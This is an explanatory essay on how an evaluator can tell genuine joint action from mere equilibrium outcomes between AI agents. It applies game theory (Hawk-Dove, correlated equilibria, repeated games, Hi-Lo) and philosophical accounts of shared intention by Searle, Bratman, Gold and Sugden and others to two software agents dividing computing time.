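# How to tell joint action from equilibrium outcomes in multi-agent AI systems

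## How an equilibrium can look like acting together

Joint action is something that two or more agents do together, rather than separate actions that happen to fit. An equilibrium outcome persists because no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Philosophers have mostly studied joint action, while economists have mostly studied equilibria. Anyone evaluating a multi-agent AI system needs both ideas, because joint action and equilibrium can produce the same orderly behaviour.

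Suppose two software agents use the same block of computing time. At first both try to take the whole block, so their jobs collide and neither finishes. After a few hundred rounds the collisions stop, because one agent always takes the block and the other always waits. They may have settled on this together. Or the second agent may have learned that trying to take the block causes a collision, while the first has learned that the second stays away. The log of who took what is identical in both cases, so it can't show whether the agents are cooperating.

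The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a human version of the problem, taken from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece staged in that park. They are acting together only in the second scene, although each person runs the same path in both. Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what the participants intend. The entry is more cautious about that conclusion, and an evaluator can be too, because the example only shows that a record of movements isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

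An evaluator who mistakes an equilibrium for joint action, or the reverse, will make bad predictions. If the waiting agent waits only because a collision is worse for it, it will stop waiting once collisions do it little harm, and it has no reason to help when the other agent's job stalls. A partner in a joint plan might go on waiting, and might step in to help. The distinction also affects where responsibility lies. The same entry points out that a series of slights takes on a different meaning once the victim realises they are concerted, because he then knows what he is up against. If two agents starve a third of computing time by a joint plan, the fault lies with the plan, but if each merely takes what it can get, the fault lies closer to the rules for allocating the block. An operator can undo an equilibrium by changing the payoffs, for example by penalising an agent for taking the block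 twice in a row. Agents with a joint plan may plan around the penalty, and then the operator has to disrupt the plan itself or the channel through which they made it.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies according to how that player ranks the result. Cooperative game theory lets players make binding agreements, such as contracts, while non-cooperative game theory covers situations in which nobody can enforce a choice. Players in a non-cooperative game may still treat each other very well, because "non-cooperative" refers to the lack of enforcement.

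*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) uses a version of the Hawk-Dove game in which two agents come into conflict over a valuable resource. Playing dove means offering to share, and backing down if the other agent tries to take everything. Playing hawk means demanding the whole resource and being ready to fight for it. In each cell of the payoff table, agent 1's payoff is listed first.

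| | Agent 2: dove | Agent 2: hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Fighting costs both of them dearly, and half the resource is worth more than half of what the whole is worth (2 against 1.5).

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the others choose. The best response to a dove is hawk, which gives 3 instead of 2. The best response to a hawk is dove, which gives 0 instead of −5. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the rest. The table has two, hawk-dove and dove-hawk (agent 1's choice comes first). Hawk-hawk is not an equilibrium because either agent would do better by switching to dove, and dove-dove is not one because either would do better by switching to hawk. The two agents in the computing-time example are in the hawk-dove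 cell. The one that waits gets 0, but it would get −5 if it fought.

The pattern holds only if each agent correctly expects what the other will do. Gold and Sugden assume that the pattern is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses the example of a class whose teacher will be late to show how this differs from everyone merely knowing something. Each student may know about the delay but think that she alone knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

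In Hawk-Dove, agent 1 expects agent 2 to play dove and so intends to play hawk, while agent 2 expects hawk and so intends to play dove. All of this can be common knowledge between them, yet each agent is still just doing what is best for itself. Gold and Sugden consider it clear that not all Nash equilibria are joint actions, but they argue that this one satisfies the leading definitions of shared intention.

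### Separate learners can reach the same pattern

Common knowledge is a strong assumption to make about two programs, and the pattern doesn't require it. Suppose an agent thinks the other will play hawk with probability p. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For dove that is 2(1 − p) + 0p, or 2 − 2p. For hawk it is 3(1 − p) − 5p, or 3 − 8p. Hawk is the better choice if p is below 1/6, dove is better if p is above 1/6, and the two are equal at p = 1/6.

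Now suppose each agent estimates p from what it has seen so far. If agent 1 estimates that agent 2 plays hawk 10% of the time, and agent 2 estimates that agent 1 does so 25% of the time, then agent 1 plays hawk and agent 2 plays dove. Each new observation moves the estimates further apart, so chance events in the first few rounds decide which agent plays hawk and which plays dove from then on.

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, review the general result for two large populations whose members meet at random, such as buyers and sellers. If, in each population, the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common, then from almost any starting point one population ends up playing hawk and the other dove. Gold and Sugden's payoffs fall within the class of games the paper studies. When they are rescaled so that sharing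 is worth 1 and fighting 0, the hawk gets 1/7 more than it would from sharing and the dove gets 2/7 less. Two laboratory experiments with people had the same result, though in both the screen showed each participant the exact current payoff of each action.

Arigapudi and his co-authors add an exception. When newcomers judge from a small sample of past encounters, the populations can instead settle into a state where both sides mix their actions and hawks often meet hawks. Learning therefore doesn't guarantee an orderly pattern, but two learners who fall into one can do so without anyone arranging it.

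The value p = 1/6 also gives the game its third Nash equilibrium, a mixed one in which each agent independently plays hawk with probability 1/6. Neither can do better by changing, because both actions have the same expected payoff, 2 − 2/6 = 5/3. On average, they share in 25 rounds out of 36, one takes and the other yields in 10, and they fight in 1. An observer would see two agents that share about 69% of the time and receive equal payoffs on average, and could easily take them for partners that occasionally lapse.

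### What a common signal adds

The agents can avoid even the one fight in 36 if they receive recommendations from outside the game. The encyclopedia entry on common knowledge describes a friend who hides a pea under one of three shells and privately gives each of two players a recommendation that depends on which shell hides the pea. Both players know how the scheme works, but each hears only her own recommendation and is free to ignore it. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is best for each player as long as the other follows hers.

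What is the best scheme for Hawk-Dove that treats both agents alike? Let a be the probability that the signal recommends dove-dove, b the probability of each of the two one-sided outcomes, and c the probability of hawk-hawk. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, puts the condition for equilibrium as a set of inequalities, one for each recommendation and each way of disobeying it. In this game there are two for each agent:

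- An agent that hears "dove" must not gain by playing hawk: 2a ≥ 3a − 5b, which simplifies to a ≤ 5b.
- An agent that hears "hawk" must not gain by playing dove: 3b − 5c ≥ 2b, which simplifies to b ≥ 5c.

Each agent expects 2a + 3b − 5c. Fights only lower that figure, so c should be 0, which leaves a + 2b = 1. Moving probability from the one-sided outcomes to sharing raises the payoff, so a should be as large as the first condition allows, a = 5b. The signal then recommends dove-dove with probability 5/7 and each one-sided outcome with probability 1/7, and each agent expects 10/7 + 3/7 = 13/7, or about 1.86. (A scheme that gives each of those three outcomes a probability of one third, like the one with the shells, yields only 5/3 with these payoffs, no better than independent mixing.)

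Under the best scheme, an agent that hears "dove" can work out that the other agent also heard "dove" with probability 5/6 and heard "hawk" with probability 1/6. At exactly these odds, sharing and grabbing give it the same expected payoff. If the scheme told both agents to share any more often, an agent that heard "dove" would do better to grab.

The signal is hard to spot from outside. Agents that follow it share in 71% of rounds, compared with 69% for agents that mix independently. The clearer difference is that agents following the signal never fight, but this takes many rounds to notice, because independent mixers have about a 6% chance of going 100 rounds without a fight.

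Aumann also proved a more general result. Suppose that all players start from the same prior probabilities about the state of the world and differ only in the information they have since received, and that each always maximises its own expected payoff given what it knows. Then their choices, as an outside observer would describe them, form a correlated equilibrium. No player has to randomise, and no third party has to set anything up. The common prior is a strong assumption, but where it holds, separately rational agents can produce correlated choices unaided, so a correlation between two agents' choices is weak evidence that they are acting together.

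Self-interested agents won't follow every signal, however. Aumann gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. Suppose the players use a coin toss to decide who exploits and who is exploited. Both would do well on average, but this isn't an equilibrium, because the player due to be exploited does better by disobeying. If two agents followed such a coin in a single encounter, their separate interests, as measured by the payoffs, would not explain it.

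### Sharing every time

In Hawk-Dove, steady sharing looks like the clearest sign of partnership. When both agents play dove, each gets 2, which is more than either can expect from mixing or from the best symmetric signal, and their combined payoff is the highest in the game.

| Pattern of play | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Equilibrium in a single round? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dove-dove | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
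| Best symmetric signal | 13/7 | 13/7 | 26/7 | Yes, given the signal |
| Independent mixing | 5/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 | Yes |
| Hawk-dove | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Hawk-hawk | −5 | −5 | −10 | No |

The totals make sense only if both agents' payoffs are in the same unit, such as money earned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that payoffs by themselves can't be compared between players.

If the agents meet only once and understand the game, sharing calls for some explanation beyond self-interest, since each agent is passing up a payoff of 3. If they meet repeatedly, self-interest can be enough to explain sharing. Suppose each agent gives the next round a weight w, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. A low weight can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round. Suppose also that both agents follow the same rule. They share as long as both have always shared,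 but if one agent claims the whole resource, that agent plays dove in every later round and the other plays hawk.

Sharing forever is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w). Claiming is worth 3 now and 0 in every later round, for a total of 3. Sharing is at least as good when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or w ≥ 1/3, which means the agent cares about the next round at least a third as much as about this one.

The threat behind this is credible because the punishment is itself the one-sided equilibrium. Once it starts, the offender's best response is to yield, and the other agent earns 3 a round instead of 2. A milder threat requires more patience. If a claim only sent both agents back to independent mixing, the offender would get 3 now and 5/3 in every later round, and sharing would do at least as well as claiming only when w is at least 3/4.

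The economists Fudenberg and Maskin studied what such threats can sustain when players discount the future, and they name Friedman as an early predecessor. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain almost any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. In Hawk-Dove, an agent can always get at least 0 by playing dove. So two purely self-interested agents who put enough weight on the future can keep up an even split, a lopsided one, or a system of turns.

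Order, a common signal, and benefit to both agents therefore do not prove joint action. They do not count against it either, because two agents could make a plan together that is also an equilibrium.

A judge therefore has to choose a criterion before looking at the data, which means deciding what would make it true that these agents acted together: a shared intention, a way of reasoning, a commitment, or some feature of their behaviour. The judge then designs a test by changing a payoff, partner or obstacle in a way that agents acting together would respond to differently from separate optimisers. Before a positive result counts for much, the judge has to rule out other causes, such as training that gave both agents the same habits. The next step is to measure how strongly the agents' actions depend on each other, and only then to inspect their messages and internal states. A message like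 "let's split it" doesn't settle the question, because two self-interested agents in the repeated game above would also have every reason to send it.

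## Shared intention as a criterion, and the Hawk-Dove objection

Most philosophers who write about joint action identify it by the participants' shared intention, an attitude or set of linked attitudes that makes several agents' actions one joint action. Applying this criterion to the two agents that divide up computing time means examining their plans rather than the log of who took what. The criterion only helps if its definition excludes agents that merely play best responses to each other, and philosophers have found such a definition hard to write.

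### We-intentions

In 1988 the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to build the attitude out of ordinary materials. Take a joint action that consists of one part for each of two agents. In Gold and Sugden's summary, agent 1 has a "we-intention" towards that action if:

- agent 1 intends to do its own part,
- agent 1 believes that agent 2 will do its part, and
- agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that agent 1 will do its part, and so on through further layers of belief.

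Philosophers call such an account reductive, because it uses nothing beyond the intentions and beliefs of individuals.

John Searle objected in 1990 that Tuomela and Miller's conditions also fit people who aren't acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a business school class that has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which says that people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by being selfish, and believes that the others will do the same. Searle compared them with graduates who hold the same theory but make a pact to help humanity by each being selfish. Both groups may behave the same way, but in his view only the graduates who made the pact are acting together. Tuomela and Miller can't repair their account by having each graduate intend to do his part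 "in our shared activity", because shared activity is what they set out to explain.

Searle concluded that we-intentions are primitive, meaning that no combination of individual intentions and beliefs adds up to one. In his example, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours. Jones thinks "We intend to make the sauce by means of me stirring", and his stirring relates to the sauce roughly as pulling a trigger relates to firing a gun. A we-intention is about "us", but it belongs to one person and doesn't require a partner. A man who thinks he is helping someone push a stalled car can have a we-intention while the other person is only stretching his calves before a run. So establishing that one agent has a we-intention wouldn't show that two agents share one. Two we-intentions might not be enough either, since one agent could intend that "we" go to the beach and the other that "we" spend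 the day in the library. According to the encyclopedia entry, Searle doesn't explain how the two have to fit together.

### The objection, step by step

Gold and Sugden argue that neither account, Tuomela and Miller's included, excludes the one-sided equilibrium in Hawk-Dove, where agent 1 claims the resource and agent 2 yields.

1. Because it is common knowledge who usually claims and who usually yields, agent 1 intends to play hawk and agent 2 intends to play dove.
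2. Now treat the pair of choices, hawk-dove, as the candidate joint action. Each agent intends its own component and believes that the other will carry out the other component. Common knowledge supplies all the further layers of belief.
3. Each agent therefore has a we-intention towards hawk-dove, although each has only worked out what is best for itself.

The argument applies beyond Hawk-Dove because in a Nash equilibrium, as economists usually interpret it, each player acts intentionally on true beliefs about what the others will do, and the core conditions require little more. Gold and Sugden apply the same argument to a prisoner's dilemma in which two people fish the same waters, each takes a large catch, and the combined catch ruins the stock. Few people would call this joint action.

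Tuomela and Miller can partly answer the fishing case. They require that an agent does its part in order for the participants to succeed in the total action, and neither fisher takes a large catch so that both will. A note in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends the account similarly, pointing out that it concerns people who intend to do their *parts*. But Hawk-Dove is harder to exclude. Agent 1 plays hawk because agent 2 will play dove, and each choice makes sense only as one half of the pattern. We can't tell whether agent 2's yielding is its part in something or just its best move unless we already know whether the agents are acting together. Tuomela and Miller also restrict their account to "joint social actions", but they define these as situations in which agents act together, so using the restriction to exclude Hawk-Dove assumes that its agents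 are not acting together.

Searle's account has the same gap. It gives no clear reason to deny that agent 1 has a we-intention to bring about hawk-dove by playing hawk. Searle could answer that the two players aren't cooperating in pursuit of a collective goal, but he analyses neither "cooperation" nor "collective goal". Gold and Sugden propose looking at the reasoning that produces an intention instead of the intention itself.

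Suppose a scoring guide requires reviewers to record joint action when "each agent does its part in pursuit of a common goal". Reviewers who disagree about the computing-time log will also disagree about whether the waiting agent has a part and whether there is a common goal, and nothing in the guide will settle the disagreement.

### Bratman's seven conditions

Michael Bratman gives the most detailed reductive account. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) starts with two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a third, the Stranger, walks alongside. All three keep roughly the same pace without bumping into each other. Each walker's relation to the Stranger may well be an equilibrium under common knowledge, because each is doing what he thinks best given what the others are doing, and all of this is out in the open. Bratman therefore agrees with Gold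 and Sugden that equilibrium isn't enough for joint action. They disagree about whether his conditions add what is missing.

They depend on his view of individual intention. Someone who intends an end is under rational pressure to find means to it, to discard options that would prevent it, and to keep it consistent with their other plans. Belief brings no such pressure. A socially awkward guest may expect to offend someone at a party, but he doesn't have to work out how.

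When two people share an intention to walk together, on Bratman's account, all of the following hold.

- Each intends *that they walk*, and not only to do his own walking. "Walking together" has to have a neutral sense here, one that also covers walking beside the Stranger, or the definition would be circular.
- Their intentions interlock: each intends that they walk partly by way of the other's intention that they walk. Bratman contrasts this with a mafia case, in which each of two people intends that "we" go for a walk but means to bring it about by twisting the other's arm. Both intend the walk, but neither intends it to come about through the other's intention.
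- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, which means that it is possible to carry out all of them together. If one traveller wants to drive to New York and the other intends to trick him onto the train, both intend the trip but the trickster does not intend that their plans mesh.
- Each is disposed to help the other do his part, at least when the help is needed and not too burdensome.
- Each one's intention persists only as long as the other's does. This interdependence concerns keeping the intention, not forming it in the first place.
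- Each adjusts his intentions and actions to the other's in ways that track the joint activity. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other, but their responses don't serve a joint activity.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

The disposition to help follows largely from the intention itself. If agent 1 intends that both agents walk, then agent 2's walking is part of what agent 1 intends, and anything that threatens it also threatens agent 1's own plan. Agent 1 then has a reason to help, because intending an end ordinarily creates pressure to find means to it. Bratman explains the pressure to keep plans compatible in the same way, so the social behaviour comes from applying the norms of individual planning to an intention that, unusually, includes another agent's action.

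Bratman appeals to interdependence to answer the objection that no one can intend another agent's action. If each agent knows that the other will keep the intention to act together as long as he keeps his own, and that they will act if both keep it, then each can reasonably think that his own intention helps settle whether they act together.

Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency* compressed the account into five conditions, which Ludwig sets out in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. First, each agent intends the joint activity, by way of both agents' intentions, mutual responsiveness and meshing sub-plans. Second, each believes that these intentions will lead to the activity if they persist, and that the intentions depend on each other to persist. Third, the intentions do depend on each other in this way. Fourth, all of this is common knowledge. Fifth, the shared intention leads to the activity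 through public mutual responsiveness that tracks the intended end. The disposition to help is no longer a separate condition, though the reasoning that produces it still applies.

According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of course notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, Bratman offered his conditions in 1992 as both necessary and sufficient for shared intention, but since 1997 he has claimed only that they are sufficient. Gold and Sugden's objection is unaffected, because a case that meets the conditions without being joint action would still refute the weaker claim. But if two agents fail one of the conditions, an evaluator can't conclude that they acted separately, since there may be other ways to share an intention.

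### Expecting an outcome and intending it

Bratman replies to Gold and Sugden that expecting an outcome is different from intending it. He argues that equilibrium under common knowledge secures something close to interdependence, but doesn't ensure that anyone intends the joint activity. Nor does it ensure interlocking, the intention to mesh, the disposition to help, or responsiveness that tracks the joint activity. The Stranger, for example, might want to thwart the man beside him but know that he can't. He expects both of them to keep walking, and does what he thinks best given that. He might even prefer to push the other man along, if he were strong enough. He does not intend that they walk together, and if the other man tripped, he might not help him up.

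The same distinction applies to Hawk-Dove. Agent 2 expects the outcome hawk-dove, which gives it 0. Suppose a fault is about to stop agent 1 from claiming the resource. If agent 2 intended hawk-dove, the fault would be a problem for it to solve, but if it is only playing its best response, it benefits from the fault. It will get 2 if agent 1 ends up playing dove, and 3 if it learns of the fault early enough to claim the resource itself.

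Agent 1 gets 3 when agent 2 yields and −5 when agent 2 fights, so even an entirely selfish agent 1 would take some trouble to help agent 2 yield, for instance by announcing its claim early. Help from the agent that yields is therefore much better evidence of a shared intention in this game than help from the agent that claims.

Gold and Sugden anticipated part of Bratman's reply, however. In their argument against him, agent 1 *intends* the hawk-dove outcome rather than merely expecting it, and believes that it will come about partly because agent 2 will play dove. Agent 1 also believes that agent 2 will play dove because it intends the same outcome, with matching beliefs about agent 1, and so on. Once both agents have the intention, Bratman can no longer dismiss the case by pointing out that belief isn't intention. The table shows what is left of Bratman's conditions. The middle column follows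 his own verdicts, except in the last row, because his equilibrium model assumes common knowledge from the start.

| Condition | Does equilibrium under common knowledge secure it? | Does it still exclude hawk-dove if both agents intend that outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intending the joint activity | No | No, the supposition grants it |
| Interlocking intentions | No | Possibly, if an agent would bypass the other's intention given the chance |
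| Intending that sub-plans mesh | No | Hardly, since one move each leaves no details to reconcile |
| Disposition to help | No | No, it normally follows from the intention |
| Interdependence | Nearly | No |
| Mutual responsiveness | No | Yes, if both move once and at the same moment |
| Common knowledge | Of the choices and values | No, the supposition can include it |

In the entry for interlocking, Gold and Sugden give agent 1 the *belief* that the outcome will come about through agent 2's intention, while Bratman requires agent 1 to *intend* that it come about that way. He rejects treating these as the same. But in a game with one move each, agent 1 has no way to get agent 2 to play dove except through agent 2's intention. The two attitudes would lead to different behaviour only if agent 1 gained another way, such as the power to lock agent 2 out. So the difference is real, but an observer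 cannot detect it in the game as described.

Whether the remaining case is a counterexample depends on how seriously one takes the supposition that both agents have hawk-dove as an end. If agent 2 does, so that it would protect agent 1's claim and pass up chances to upset it, calling the result joint action seems reasonable. Two friends who decide that one of them should have the last seat are in a similar position. The supposition is easy to accept for agent 1, which gets its best outcome, and harder to accept for agent 2, which has a reason to avoid a fight but no evident reason to want the other agent to get everything. Bratman's reply therefore works for ordinary equilibrium play in Hawk-Dove. It is less secure in games where both agents want the same outcome, because each may well intend that outcome for its own reasons.

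### Prepackaged cooperation

Bratman could also exclude Hawk-Dove by arguing that the players move only once, whereas intentions in his account guide activity over time. Gold and Sugden reply that one can repeat the game. Suppose the activity is a long series of encounters in which agent 1 always claims and agent 2 always yields. Each choice is then a sub-plan, and the sub-plans mesh.

Gold and Sugden acknowledge that Bratman requires more than this. His 1992 paper on shared cooperative activity requires that, in at least some circumstances, each agent would help the other with a new problem. It also excludes what he called prepackaged cooperation, in which the participants fix all the roles in advance and then perform them without further interaction. Carrying out such a plan isn't a shared cooperative activity, though making it may have been. Two people singing a duet, by contrast, keep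 adjusting to each other as they sing. Gold and Sugden find the intuition clear but complain that Bratman doesn't analyse how this responsiveness works. Their complaint is fair, because agents in a repeated game also respond to each other. Their responses have to track a joint end to count as joint action, and someone has to specify that end before anyone can check.

Requiring responsiveness during the performance also excludes some cases that look like joint action. Ludwig describes a team of saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, to reduce the risk of discovery. They cannot adjust to each other as they go, yet they carry out the sabotage together. Software agents could easily do the same. Suppose the two computing agents exchange messages once, agree that one will take the odd hours and the other the even hours, and then each follow a timer. An evaluator who looked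 only at the following week, and not at the messages from the first hour that show the agreement, would find no responsiveness and might conclude that the agents had never cooperated.

Ruling out prepackaged cooperation excludes the one-move Hawk-Dove game only from the narrower category of shared *cooperative* activity. It doesn't show that agents following a fixed pattern have no shared intention.

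### Is common knowledge necessary?

Gold and Sugden's players have common knowledge of their situation, and the walkers and the Stranger may too, so common knowledge can't be what separates joint action from equilibrium. Olle Blomberg argues that reductive accounts of joint action should drop the common knowledge condition. In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (2016), he contends that even without common knowledge, participants can be jointly responsible for what they do and can treat each other as partners instead of as "social tools". He considers three arguments for the condition and rejects two. He finds the third intuitively compelling, but argues that it depends on premises a reductionist can't accept. In *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* (2015), he argues that either the condition is unnecessary or the reductionist has failed to account for intentional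 joint action.

Ludwig argues differently for a similar conclusion, that common knowledge isn't part of what a shared intention is. When the stakes are high, people can rationally form the interlocking intentions Bratman describes even if each doubts that the plan will work or that the others will stick to it. These people lack common knowledge that the conditions for shared intention hold. Yet if their intentions succeed in the intended way, it is hard to deny that they acted together. He says that adding common knowledge to conditions that were already sufficient is like adding that everyone wears an orange hat. He accepts, however, that common knowledge makes a shared intention more stable.

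Bratman has moved some way in this direction. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), he requires only that the elements of a shared intention be "to a large extent out in the open", so that each participant can learn of them from evidence. He also allows the more complicated parts of the intentions to remain implicit, as dispositions to respond to the other's plans.

This makes the criterion easier to apply to AI agents, because an evaluator doesn't have to establish an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. But it also makes such beliefs weak evidence of shared intention. If agent 1's record shows an accurate model of agent 2, including agent 2's model of agent 1, then agent 1 could equally be a good partner or a good opponent.

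### Partners and tools

A harder problem for Bratman arises when two agents have the same goal and each uses the other to reach it. In his lecture notes *A Counterexample to Bratman*, Butterfill discusses an example he credits to Blomberg. Ayesha and Beatrice are bitter rivals, each with one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car. They are so evenly matched in strength that neither can steer alone. Ayesha wants both of them to die, so she intends that they drive over a cliff, and she plans to force Beatrice to cooperate at gunpoint. Then a jolt throws the gun out of reach. Ayesha realises that Beatrice has been thinking exactly as she has and also intends that they drive over the cliff. Ayesha keeps her intention but now relies on Beatrice's intention instead of the gun.

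With the gun, the case resembles Bratman's mafia walk, and his requirement that intentions interlock excludes it. Without the gun, Ayesha and Beatrice each intend the outcome by way of the other's intention, and their plans for the steering wheel are compatible. Each would help the other to steer, since neither can reach the cliff alone. Bratman's conditions seem to hold, but many people would hesitate to say that the two are acting together as the friends Thelma and Louise do when they drive off a cliff to evade capture. Butterfill once took the example to be a counterexample but is now unsure.

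Butterfill's second example doesn't depend on how one feels about deadly enemies. Ayesha and Ahmed are moving a ball on a table that each can tilt along only one axis. One intends that they make the ball hit a red square, and the other intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Their plans are compatible, and each takes account of the other's intention, but only as an opportunity to exploit or a constraint to work around. Butterfill thinks they are clearly not acting as one. Beatrice and Baldric do the same, except that they happen to have the same target, and neither makes any use of that fact. Butterfill argues that this coincidence can't turn separate action into joint action, since nothing in how they plan has changed, although it is enough to satisfy Bratman's conditions.

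The argument is good against the simpler version of the conditions that Butterfill uses: the two interlocking intentions, meshing sub-plans and common knowledge. Bratman could answer that the later conditions require more, in particular interdependence and responsiveness that tracks a joint end. But if each player needs the other to hit the target, self-interest can produce much of that too. Evaluators are also likely to meet similar cases, since developers often give several agents the same objective. Two agents with identical instructions may each plan around the other without treating the objective as shared.

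Ludwig shows how hard it is to say when people share an intention. Two gangsters from rival families in Miami each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other intends to lure him to the same deserted lot, overpower him and put him in the trunk of a car, and all this is common knowledge. Their plans mesh until they reach the lot, but they share no intention to go to New York. But a brother and sister working on a project may quietly sabotage some of each other's contributions, so as not to be outshone, and still complete the project together. People can also act together despite an honest mistake. Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where Jake is to start, still paint the house together. Ludwig suggests that partners must intend to be on the same page about their roles, within some margin of error, but he doesn't claim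 to know how wide the margin should be.

Butterfill (2025) now doubts that one account can cover every case of shared intention. He reviews three strategies, one of which builds shared intention out of individual attitudes, and argues that each correctly describes some cases that the others can't. If he is right, a pair of agents that doesn't fit Bratman's description may still share an intention of another kind.

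### Mixed motives

Gold and Sugden hold that a definition of shared intention has to exclude equilibrium. Some recent work instead uses equilibrium reasoning as part of its account of joint intention. It deals with agents with mixed motives, who want a joint project to succeed but may each have good reason, all things considered, not to contribute. The account links the agents' individual intentions to conditions on the combinations of strategies in the underlying game. It is also counterfactual, in that whether the agents have a joint intention depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances.

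Repeated Hawk-Dove shows why one might want such an account. Suppose two agents share the resource every round, but each is tempted to claim all of it and only the threat of losing all later rounds holds it back. The temptation alone doesn't seem to prove that the agents have no joint intention, since people with a firm agreement are often tempted to break it. Bratman's account also allows for this, because participants can have different reasons for taking part, and each may keep its intention simply because it can't succeed without the other.

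However, an account that allows equilibrium play must use its counterfactual part to distinguish joint intention from equilibrium alone. An evaluator would therefore need to know how the agents behave when circumstances change.

### What an evaluator would have to observe

Whether an AI agent has intentions is a question about its internal states, but its behaviour can at least show whether it does what a shared intention would require. In the computing-time example, the most informative observation is what the waiting agent does when the other agent's job fails. A separate optimiser will take the free block, while a partner has a reason to help restart the job, or at least to leave the block free in the meantime. Help is stronger evidence of a shared intention if it leaves the waiting agent worse off and the other agent will have no chance to return it, because otherwise the waiting agent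 might be helping only to benefit in future rounds.

The agent that takes the block needs a different test, because it benefits from the other's waiting in any case. Suppose it gains the ability to suspend the other agent's jobs by force. If it intends the arrangement to work through the other agent's own intention, it won't use that ability as long as the other is willing to wait. If it regards the other agent as an obstacle, it has a reason to use force, because doing so removes the risk of a collision. The same test applies to the handcuffed rivals. Ayesha's intention looks much less like a partner's if she would pick up the gun again as soon as she could reach it.

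An evaluator would also want to see what happens when the details of the plan conflict, for example if the block moves to a machine that only one of the agents can use. Agents with a shared intention should look for a new arrangement that lets both carry out their parts, and should reject any option that would stop the other from doing so, even if it is convenient. Separate optimisers may also reach a new arrangement, but each will favour the option with the highest payoff for itself. The two predictions differ only if one agent's highest-payoff option would wreck the joint plan, so the evaluator has to know the payoffs in both the old and new situations.

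An evaluator cannot make any of these observations if the agents repeat a fixed pattern and nothing goes wrong. The evaluator then needs the records from when the pattern began, including any messages, to find out whether the agents arranged it together or each settled into it alone. If those records are missing, the absence of help or adjustment in the later log is not evidence against a shared intention, because nothing happened that called for either.

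## Team reasoning as a criterion

Gold and Sugden exclude hawk-dove by looking at how the agents reached their intentions. They propose that an intention is collective if it came from team reasoning. In team reasoning, an agent asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then sets out to do its part. If the agent instead asked "What should I do?", its intention is individual, even if it fits well with the other agent's.

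In *Team Reasoning*, Gold credits Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach with separately developing the theory to deal with games that are puzzles for ordinary game theory. The simplest of these games is Hi-Lo.

### Hi-Lo

Two agents each choose "high" or "low" without communicating.

| | Agent 2: high | Agent 2: low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

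Both-high and both-low are each a Nash equilibrium, because the best response to high is high and the best response to low is low. This is true even though both agents want the same thing and it seems obvious that both should play high. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will play high with probability p, then high has an expected payoff of 2p and low has an expected payoff of 1 − p, so high is the better choice when p is above 1/3. But p depends on what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects, and so on. Common knowledge that both agents are rational doesn't settle p, because a rational agent that expected low would play low. Agent 1 also can't argue that agent 2 will play high because high is obviously rational, since the theory was supposed to explain why high is rational.

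People have little trouble with Hi-Lo games. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which 56 students played two of them. High paid ten times as much as low in one game, but the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 students chose high. This doesn't show that they reasoned as teams, because anyone who expected the other player to pick at random would also choose high. Gold and Sugden accept that such explanations work, but they find it unsatisfactory to explain success in so simple a game by assuming imperfect rationality.

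To separate the explanations, experimenters have since made coordination harder. One way is to draw attention to the low-paying option, for instance by calling it "rose" and telling participants that most earlier players chose "rose". According to Gold, a small pilot of this kind by Bacharach and Guerra gave modest support to team reasoning. Four other experiments added more options or made the payoffs unequal, and compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, in which each player assumes the others think one fewer step ahead than it does. The results were mixed, and Gold considers the experiments too few to support a conclusion.

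### The two schemas

Gold and Sugden write each kind of reasoning as a schema, a list of premises followed by a conclusion about what to do. In these schemas, S is a group, U is a payoff function that measures how well the group does, and A is a combination of actions, one for each member.

| | Individual reasoning | Team reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Premise 1** | I must choose left or right. | I belong to S. |
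| **Premise 2** | Choosing left leads to outcome 1. | It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S. |
| **Premise 3** | Choosing right leads to outcome 2. | It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible. |
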